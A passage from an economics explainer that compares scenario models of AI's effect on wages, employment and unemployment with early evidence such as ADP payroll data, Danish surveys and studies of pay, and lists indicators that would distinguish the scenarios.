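The value of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true response could be close to zero. Montes-Rojas and his co-authors chose preferences under which people do not work less when they become richer. In the substantial scenario, however, capital income is 19 percent above the no-AI path, and some recipients may retire early or cut their hours. If the workforce shrank by 0.06 percent for each 1 percent rise in capital income, that would cancel the extra 1.1 percent. In Yango's model, better AI slightly raises the number of children people have, and parents spend some of their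 working time on childcare. In Carpena and Galle's version with flexible hours, by contrast, half of the estimated income gain comes from people working more.

The response would also differ between the two groups, which the average does not show. In 2030 in the substantial scenario, the cognitive wage is slightly below the no-AI path, while the all-other wage is 5.9 percent above it because employers there cannot find enough people. If workers already in that group, such as electricians, also worked half a percent more hours for each percent of extra pay, they would fill part of the gap without anyone having to retrain. Employers' demand for labour falls by half a percent for each percent increase in pay, so at unchanged output the wage gain would be roughly half as large, about 3 percent.

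### Supply to particular occupations

The supply of labour to a single occupation can change far more than the total supply, because people can move in from other occupations. AI may speed up this movement by letting less qualified people do the work, for example by helping paralegals prepare documents that used to require a lawyer.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, build on the expertise framework of Autor and Thompson to measure this effect. They use language models to rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations requires with and without an AI assistant. AI can lower the expertise an occupation needs by taking over its hardest tasks or by making the remaining ones easier. They then estimate how many more workers would qualify.

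In the simplest version, an occupation's wage depends on a race between productivity and scarcity. If $\theta$ is the elasticity of demand for its output, $A$ the output of each worker and $L$ the number of workers,

$$\Delta\ln w\approx\left(1-\frac{1}{\theta}\right)\Delta\ln A-\frac{1}{\theta}\,\Delta\ln L$$

The first term also appears in Koca's model. The second is the effect of newcomers. In the earlier example, AI took over the insurer's letters and raised a claims adjuster's pay to $30 an hour. If AI guidance also let enough clerks qualify as adjusters to increase the number of adjusters by 20 percent, adjusters' pay would fall by about 10 percent, to $27, using Koca's value of 1.78 for $\theta$.

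The number of people who qualify rises most in occupations with fairly high requirements and much less at the very top. Few workers are close to qualifying as surgeons, so even a large drop in the required expertise would bring in few new ones. Productivity gains, however, keep increasing with expertise, so wages rise strongly at the top and the people most at risk of losing their pay advantage are in the upper middle. Low-wage workers gain because some of their colleagues move up. Overall, productivity gains outweigh the effect of more people qualifying in this version, and wage inequality between occupations increases.

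A second version replaces the single scale of expertise with the time needed to retrain from each occupation to every other, because a nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer. On their own, the easier moves reduce inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, and about 80 percent of that reduction happens in the first nine years. If a constant fraction of the remaining change happened each year, a little under half of the long-run reduction would occur in the running example's three and a half years.

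In Hosseini and Lichtinger's second version, workers move in the opposite direction from the two-group model. High-wage cognitive occupations take in many workers and pay there falls, while low-wage service occupations lose workers. This inflow could happen alongside the displacement in the two-group model, which would be worse for cognitive workers than either alone, because displaced workers would compete with newcomers for the remaining cognitive jobs. Korinek and colleagues make it equally hard to change group in both directions, so a modeller would need a separate, smaller difficulty for moving into cognitive work to include lower entry barriers.

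Hosseini and Lichtinger used language models to rate how AI changes expertise, and they acknowledge that these ratings are hard to check. However, they found that people tend to delegate the tasks rated as automatable to Claude, and more often use Claude to learn how to do the tasks rated as becoming easier. Their model leaves out how fast firms adopt AI and whether AI creates new tasks.

Young people's career choices could push supply the other way. Palazzo models risk-averse people who must choose what to train for before they know what AI will do. Greater uncertainty leads fewer of them to choose exposed careers, and the resulting shortage raises expected pay there even if AI makes nobody more productive. The effect could be large in the running example, because new entrants would make up about 17 percent of the workforce after three and a half years. If 10 percent fewer of them entered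 cognitive work, the cognitive group would shrink by 1.7 percent, more than a third of the 4.8 percent reduction eventually needed.

So far, students do not seem to be reacting this way. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no sign that they are avoiding degrees exposed to AI, or that young graduates are increasingly working outside their field. One possible reason is that AI's effect on jobs is still too unclear to guide a choice of degree. Another is that universities may change what they teach, so the same degree leads to different work.

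### People who stop looking for work

Some displaced workers will retire, return to education or give up looking for a job. In the two-group model, they all become unemployed instead. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so the actual unemployment rate could be much lower than the model's even if the model is right about the number of jobs.

In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises from 3.8 to 11.9 percent of the labour force. If half of the additional unemployed stopped looking for work, the measured rate would be about 8.2 percent, even though the same number of people would have jobs. An economist comparing the model with official statistics should therefore use the share of all adults who have a job.

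In the model, cognitive pay moves towards the wage that would employ the whole group, including its additional unemployed members. If some of them left the labour force, fewer people would need jobs, so cognitive pay would fall less and those still looking would face less competition for each opening. The people who left would have lower incomes, but neither the unemployment rate nor the average wage would count them.

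In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026), Atkinson and Yamco find that young workers' employment has fallen in the more exposed occupations, mainly because fewer people move straight from outside the labour force into a job. Layoffs and unemployed people's difficulty finding work explain little of the decline. A graduate who does not start looking for work is not counted as unemployed, and the two-group model does not include such people.

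In much of Latin America, displaced workers are more likely to take informal work, such as street trading, than to report themselves as unemployed. Montes-Rojas and his co-authors model an economy in which about half the workforce is informal, formal firms import AI, and people can move freely between formal and informal jobs. Cheaper AI raises formal employment if it complements formal workers. If it replaces them, demand for them falls and the informal sector absorbs some of those displaced. Informal production uses only labour and has decreasing returns, so each person who joins adds less output than the one before. In such a country, displacement would show up as lower earnings and lost legal protections, with little change in the number of people at work.

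## Checking the predictions against what has happened so far

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the effects of AI up to mid-2026 are very small. People and firms use AI in 1.4 percent of labour's tasks. With the substantial scenario's other starting values, the first-order equations give an average wage 0.1 percent above the no-AI path and a labour share about half a percentage point below it. About 0.3 percent of all workers, or 0.5 percent of the cognitive group, would eventually have to leave that group. National statistics are too noisy to confirm or reject effects of this size. Economists who studied narrower groups of workers have found some much larger changes.

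### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They divide occupations into fifths by β rating and measure how employment changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

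| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as those of other people their age, so the shortfall is 19 percent. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13 and then 16 percent, using a regression that removed changes common to a whole firm. On the current measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

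Employment fell among young workers in the most exposed occupations because firms hired fewer of them. These workers leave their jobs less often than before, and the drop is at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. This fits the substantial scenario, in which firms shrink cognitive work by not replacing people who quit. The losses also depend on how people use AI, as the automation share in the model implies. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in automation-type use of Claude in their occupation. Assistive use had no such effect and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

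The model cannot explain the age pattern because it does not distinguish young workers from older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at reproducing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, than the tacit knowledge they gain through practice. A modeller could represent this by splitting the cognitive group by experience and giving newcomers a higher automation share.

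The size of the gap does not fit well either. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. The missing jobs therefore amount to at most 1.2 percent of the sample's employment (0.21 × 0.57 × 0.10), up to four times the 0.3 percent of workers in the model. If AI caused the whole gap and the sample represented the country, displacement would be ahead of the substantial scenario.

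### How much of the gap AI explains

Both of those conditions are doubtful. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap was 2 points and not statistically different from zero.

Exposed occupations also employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap shrinks from 18 to 9 points. This control may remove too much of the gap, since college teaches the kind of knowledge AI reproduces best. They treat the two figures as a range.

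The exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, young people's employment in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, because office work held up better in the pandemic than in-person work. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. Frank and colleagues argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that the weakening began too early for AI to be the only cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a simple return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years.

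*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the recent fall with earlier recessions. It uses government data on hiring by industry to calculate how much employment fell in exposed industries relative to other industries, and compares this fall between people aged 22 to 24 and people aged 35 to 44.

| Period | Relative change in young workers' employment (logs) |
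|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −0.168 |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −0.193 |
| 2022 to the end of 2025 | −0.178 |

Young workers in these exposed industries have had employment losses this large twice before, in recessions that preceded generative AI. In those recessions, the industries cut older workers as well, but this time older workers' employment there held steady or rose slightly.

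Meng and Chen also used the monthly Current Population Survey up to September 2026 and found a relative fall of 0.127. The fall shrinks to 0.020 and is no longer statistically significant when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally. The absolute number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed. Payroll, survey and government records all point to weaker job prospects for young people in exposed work, so that part of the finding is fairly secure, but it is much less certain that AI is the main cause.

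### Comparing people who use AI with people who do not

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about their use of AI for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared AI users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent, even for people who used chatbots every day.

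Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has also declined in Denmark. But workplaces that encourage AI use did not hire fewer young people than other workplaces, which is strong evidence that AI did not cause the decline there up to 2024. The data end before AI agents became common at work.

The earnings result is a weaker test of the two-group model. All cognitive workers in the model compete for the same jobs and earn the same wage, whether or not they use AI. Comparing users with non-users would therefore show no pay difference even in the extreme scenario, where cognitive pay in 2030 is 11.5 percent below the no-AI path. A margin of 2 percent is also too wide to detect the effects in the other two scenarios, where cognitive pay stays within half a percent of that path.

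The survey supports the model's assumption that new tasks appear in the occupations that lose old ones. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI when their employer did nothing to promote it, compared with about 17 percent when their employer did. These tasks included checking AI output and fitting AI tools into the work. The percentages are shares of people, so they cannot be used as a reinstatement ratio, which is based on tasks.

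The Danish data on job changes run against the model's prediction. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, most often into IT support and clerical work, both exposed to AI. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. This looks more like the lower entry barriers that Hosseini and Lichtinger describe than a flow out of cognitive work, though few people have switched so far.

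### What has happened to pay

The evidence on pay is contradictory. Azar and colleagues found that higher exposure went with lower pay and no detectable change in employment. Between ChatGPT's release and 2026, starting pay at the 90th percentile of exposure fell relative to the 10th by about 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level ones, with no significant change for senior positions. This relative decline affected junior workers over 40 as well as those in their twenties, so youth alone does not explain the pattern.

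They also offer more direct evidence of employer power. On average, workers are about 2.3 percent less likely to leave a firm that pays 1 percent more. Since ChatGPT came out, highly exposed workers have responded less to pay differences, while less exposed workers have responded about as much as before.

Other data show no fall in pay. In the ADP records, young people's starting pay is not clearly related to exposure. The Dallas Fed found no link between exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. Average weekly pay in the most exposed tenth of industries has risen 8.5 percent since the autumn of 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationwide. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in more exposed occupations.

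Some of this disagreement comes from the data. If firms hire fewer low-paid juniors, average pay in an industry rises even if nobody gets a raise. Azar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking at new positions, but many of the starting wages they use are estimates that a data company made from job advertisements and other sources. The ADP records contain actual pay but leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highest-paid exposed jobs.

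If the lower pay that Azar and colleagues found is real and due to AI, pay is reacting much faster than in the model. With the substantial scenario's inputs for mid-2026, firms want 0.5 percent fewer cognitive workers and 0.8 percent more workers in the other group. Even if nobody had moved between the groups and pay were fully flexible, a wage gap of about 2.7 percent (1.36 / 0.5) would balance them. Azar and colleagues found a gap of 4.9 percent in official data for 2025. The comparison is rough because their gap is between occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles, which differ more than the averages of two large groups.

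In the model, automation can harm cognitive workers through both lower pay and unemployment. The ADP records show the harm in employment, and Azar and colleagues find it in pay. Both effects are strongest for people early in their careers or low in a hierarchy, so a model with a single wage for all cognitive workers cannot properly reproduce either. A separate, more flexible wage for new hires would be a sensible first change.

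### Unemployment

Anthropic compared unemployment rates for the quarter of American workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30 percent with none, and found that the gap has barely changed since late 2022. The Economic Innovation Group found that between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points for the least exposed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that McCrory repeated Anthropic's analysis with newer data in July 2026 and still found no worsening for exposed workers relative to unexposed ones.

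Anthropic estimates that its method would detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. In the substantial scenario, unemployment rises by 1.6 points in the cognitive group by 2030 and falls by about half a point in the other group, so the method should detect that scenario before 2030, but it would never detect the modest one.

The overall unemployment rate is a less useful check. It was 4.2 percent in June 2026, already above the 3.9 percent that the modest scenario gives for 2030, but there was no sign that unemployment among exposed workers was the reason.

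Anthropic found that young people's rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, although the estimate is barely significant. Their unemployment rate did not rise, but many young people who fail to get a first job have no previous occupation, so the survey cannot count them among the unemployed from exposed occupations.

### The trap in comparing exposed with unexposed occupations

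Most of these studies compare exposed workers with less exposed ones, which is a good way to remove the effects of shocks that hit everyone, such as a recession. But AI also changes pay and employment in the less exposed group, so the difference between the groups does not equal the effect of AI on exposed workers.

The model shows how large the error can be, because it gives both the gap between the two groups and how far each group is from the no-AI path.

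| Wages at the start of 2030 | Exposed group, against no AI | Other group, against no AI | Exposed group, against the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.4% | +1.1% | −0.7% |
| Substantial | −0.3% | +5.9% | −5.9% |
| Extreme | −11.5% | +33.6% | −33.8% |

In the substantial scenario, exposed workers' pay is about 6 percent behind the other group's, but almost no lower than it would be without AI. The gap opened because employers in the other group raised pay when they could not find enough workers. In the modest scenario, an economist who compared the two groups would find a loss for exposed workers even though they have gained.

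The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the elasticity of capital supply is 1 instead of 3, the average wage in the substantial scenario is 1.6 percent below the no-AI path instead of 2.1 percent above it. The gap between the groups would hardly change, because it depends on how many workers have to move, and capital supply has almost no effect on that number. A comparison of the groups could therefore look nearly the same whether the average worker gains or loses.

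Comparing employment in exposed and other jobs can also count the same person twice. Suppose 100 young people work in each group, and then ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups now have 90 and 110 people. Exposed employment is 18 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in other jobs, although it has fallen only 10 percent and nobody is out of work.

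The 19 percent shortfall in the ADP sample may come partly from young people choosing less exposed occupations, since total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2 percent. These choices cannot explain the whole shortfall, because employment grew in every older age group over the same period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed occupations, but that finding does not cover graduates who choose a less exposed first job.

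To get from the relative effect to the actual one, an economist has to add the change in the less exposed group:

$$\Delta\ln w_{\text{exposed}}=\Delta\ln\frac{w_{\text{exposed}}}{w_{\text{other}}}+\Delta\ln w_{\text{other}}$$

The studies estimate the first term on the right. Estimating the second requires an assumption about what less exposed workers would have earned without AI, which a model like the two-group one supplies. Azar and colleagues state that their results are relative, but a reader could take "a wage decline of 4.9 percent" to mean that exposed workers earn 4.9 percent less because of AI.

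### What would tell the scenarios apart

Korinek and colleagues expect almost all of the difference between their three scenarios to appear after 2027. The scenarios start from the same reach and adoption in mid-2026 and then follow S-shaped paths. Multiplying reach by adoption gives the share of labour's tasks that people and firms do with AI.

| | Mid-2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
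|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 30% |

At the start of 2027, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by only one percentage point, a gap too small for any existing survey to detect. The following indicators should distinguish them later.

| Indicator | Current value | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 | Where the data come from |
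|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, as a share of task performances | 10%, a judgement | 20% | 40% | 60% | No direct source; the Census Bureau surveys firms |
| Automation share | About 50% in chat, 75% in business software | 50% | 75% | 90% | Anthropic's Economic Index |
| Ease of changing group ($\mu$) | 0.17, for 2010–19 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Current Population Survey |
| Cognitive occupations' share of employed people | 62.4%, for 2025 | 62% | 60.5% | 53.5% | Current Population Survey |
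| Net return on capital | 6.5%, assumed | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% | Bureau of Economic Analysis, with a different definition |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0%, assumed without AI | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | Bureau of Economic Analysis |

Adoption matters most but has the worst data, because existing surveys count the firms or workers that use AI without measuring how often they use it for each task.

The automation share comes from one company's customers. It can rise because users delegate more or because business software accounts for more of the total, so it is better to follow the chat and business figures separately.

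Estimating $\mu$ requires data on moves in both directions between the groups, which Korinek and colleagues used. A rise in moves out of cognitive work alone could mean that moving has become easier or only that the other group is hiring more. The estimate also requires several years of data, because few unemployed people in the survey find a job in any one month. The cognitive share of employment is easier to track, but it was already changing before AI.

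For early warning, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the ADP figures by age and exposure. A fall in employment among exposed workers in their thirties and forties would be more informative than a widening gap, because the current hiring slowdown has mostly not affected them. A widening gap would not show which scenario is happening, since the model has no young workers and the comparison has the problems described above.

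Official figures on productivity and the labour share are useful mainly for ruling out the extreme scenario. In the model, TFP grows 1.0 percent a year without AI. By 2030, growth with AI reaches 1.2 percent in the modest scenario, 2.3 percent in the substantial and 7.3 percent in the extreme. Ordinary swings in TFP growth could completely hide the effect in the modest scenario. Federal Reserve economists judged AI's effect on total productivity to be small so far, as the model implies for mid-2026 in all three scenarios.

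The labour share reached a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but that is weak evidence of an AI effect. The share has been declining since the 1980s, and in the model AI accounts for only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points of the fall by mid-2026, depending on the scenario. The official measure starts from a lower level than the model's 60 percent, so only its change is comparable. A fall of four points by 2030 would match the substantial scenario.

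The return on capital also needs careful interpretation, because its level depends on how statisticians value machines and buildings. A rise of half a point, as predicted in the substantial scenario, could easily have other causes, such as higher interest rates. If AI suppliers charge well above cost, their profits would also raise the measured return, even if machines had not become scarcer. An economist would need to separate the rental price of ordinary equipment and computing power from the profits of companies that sell AI.
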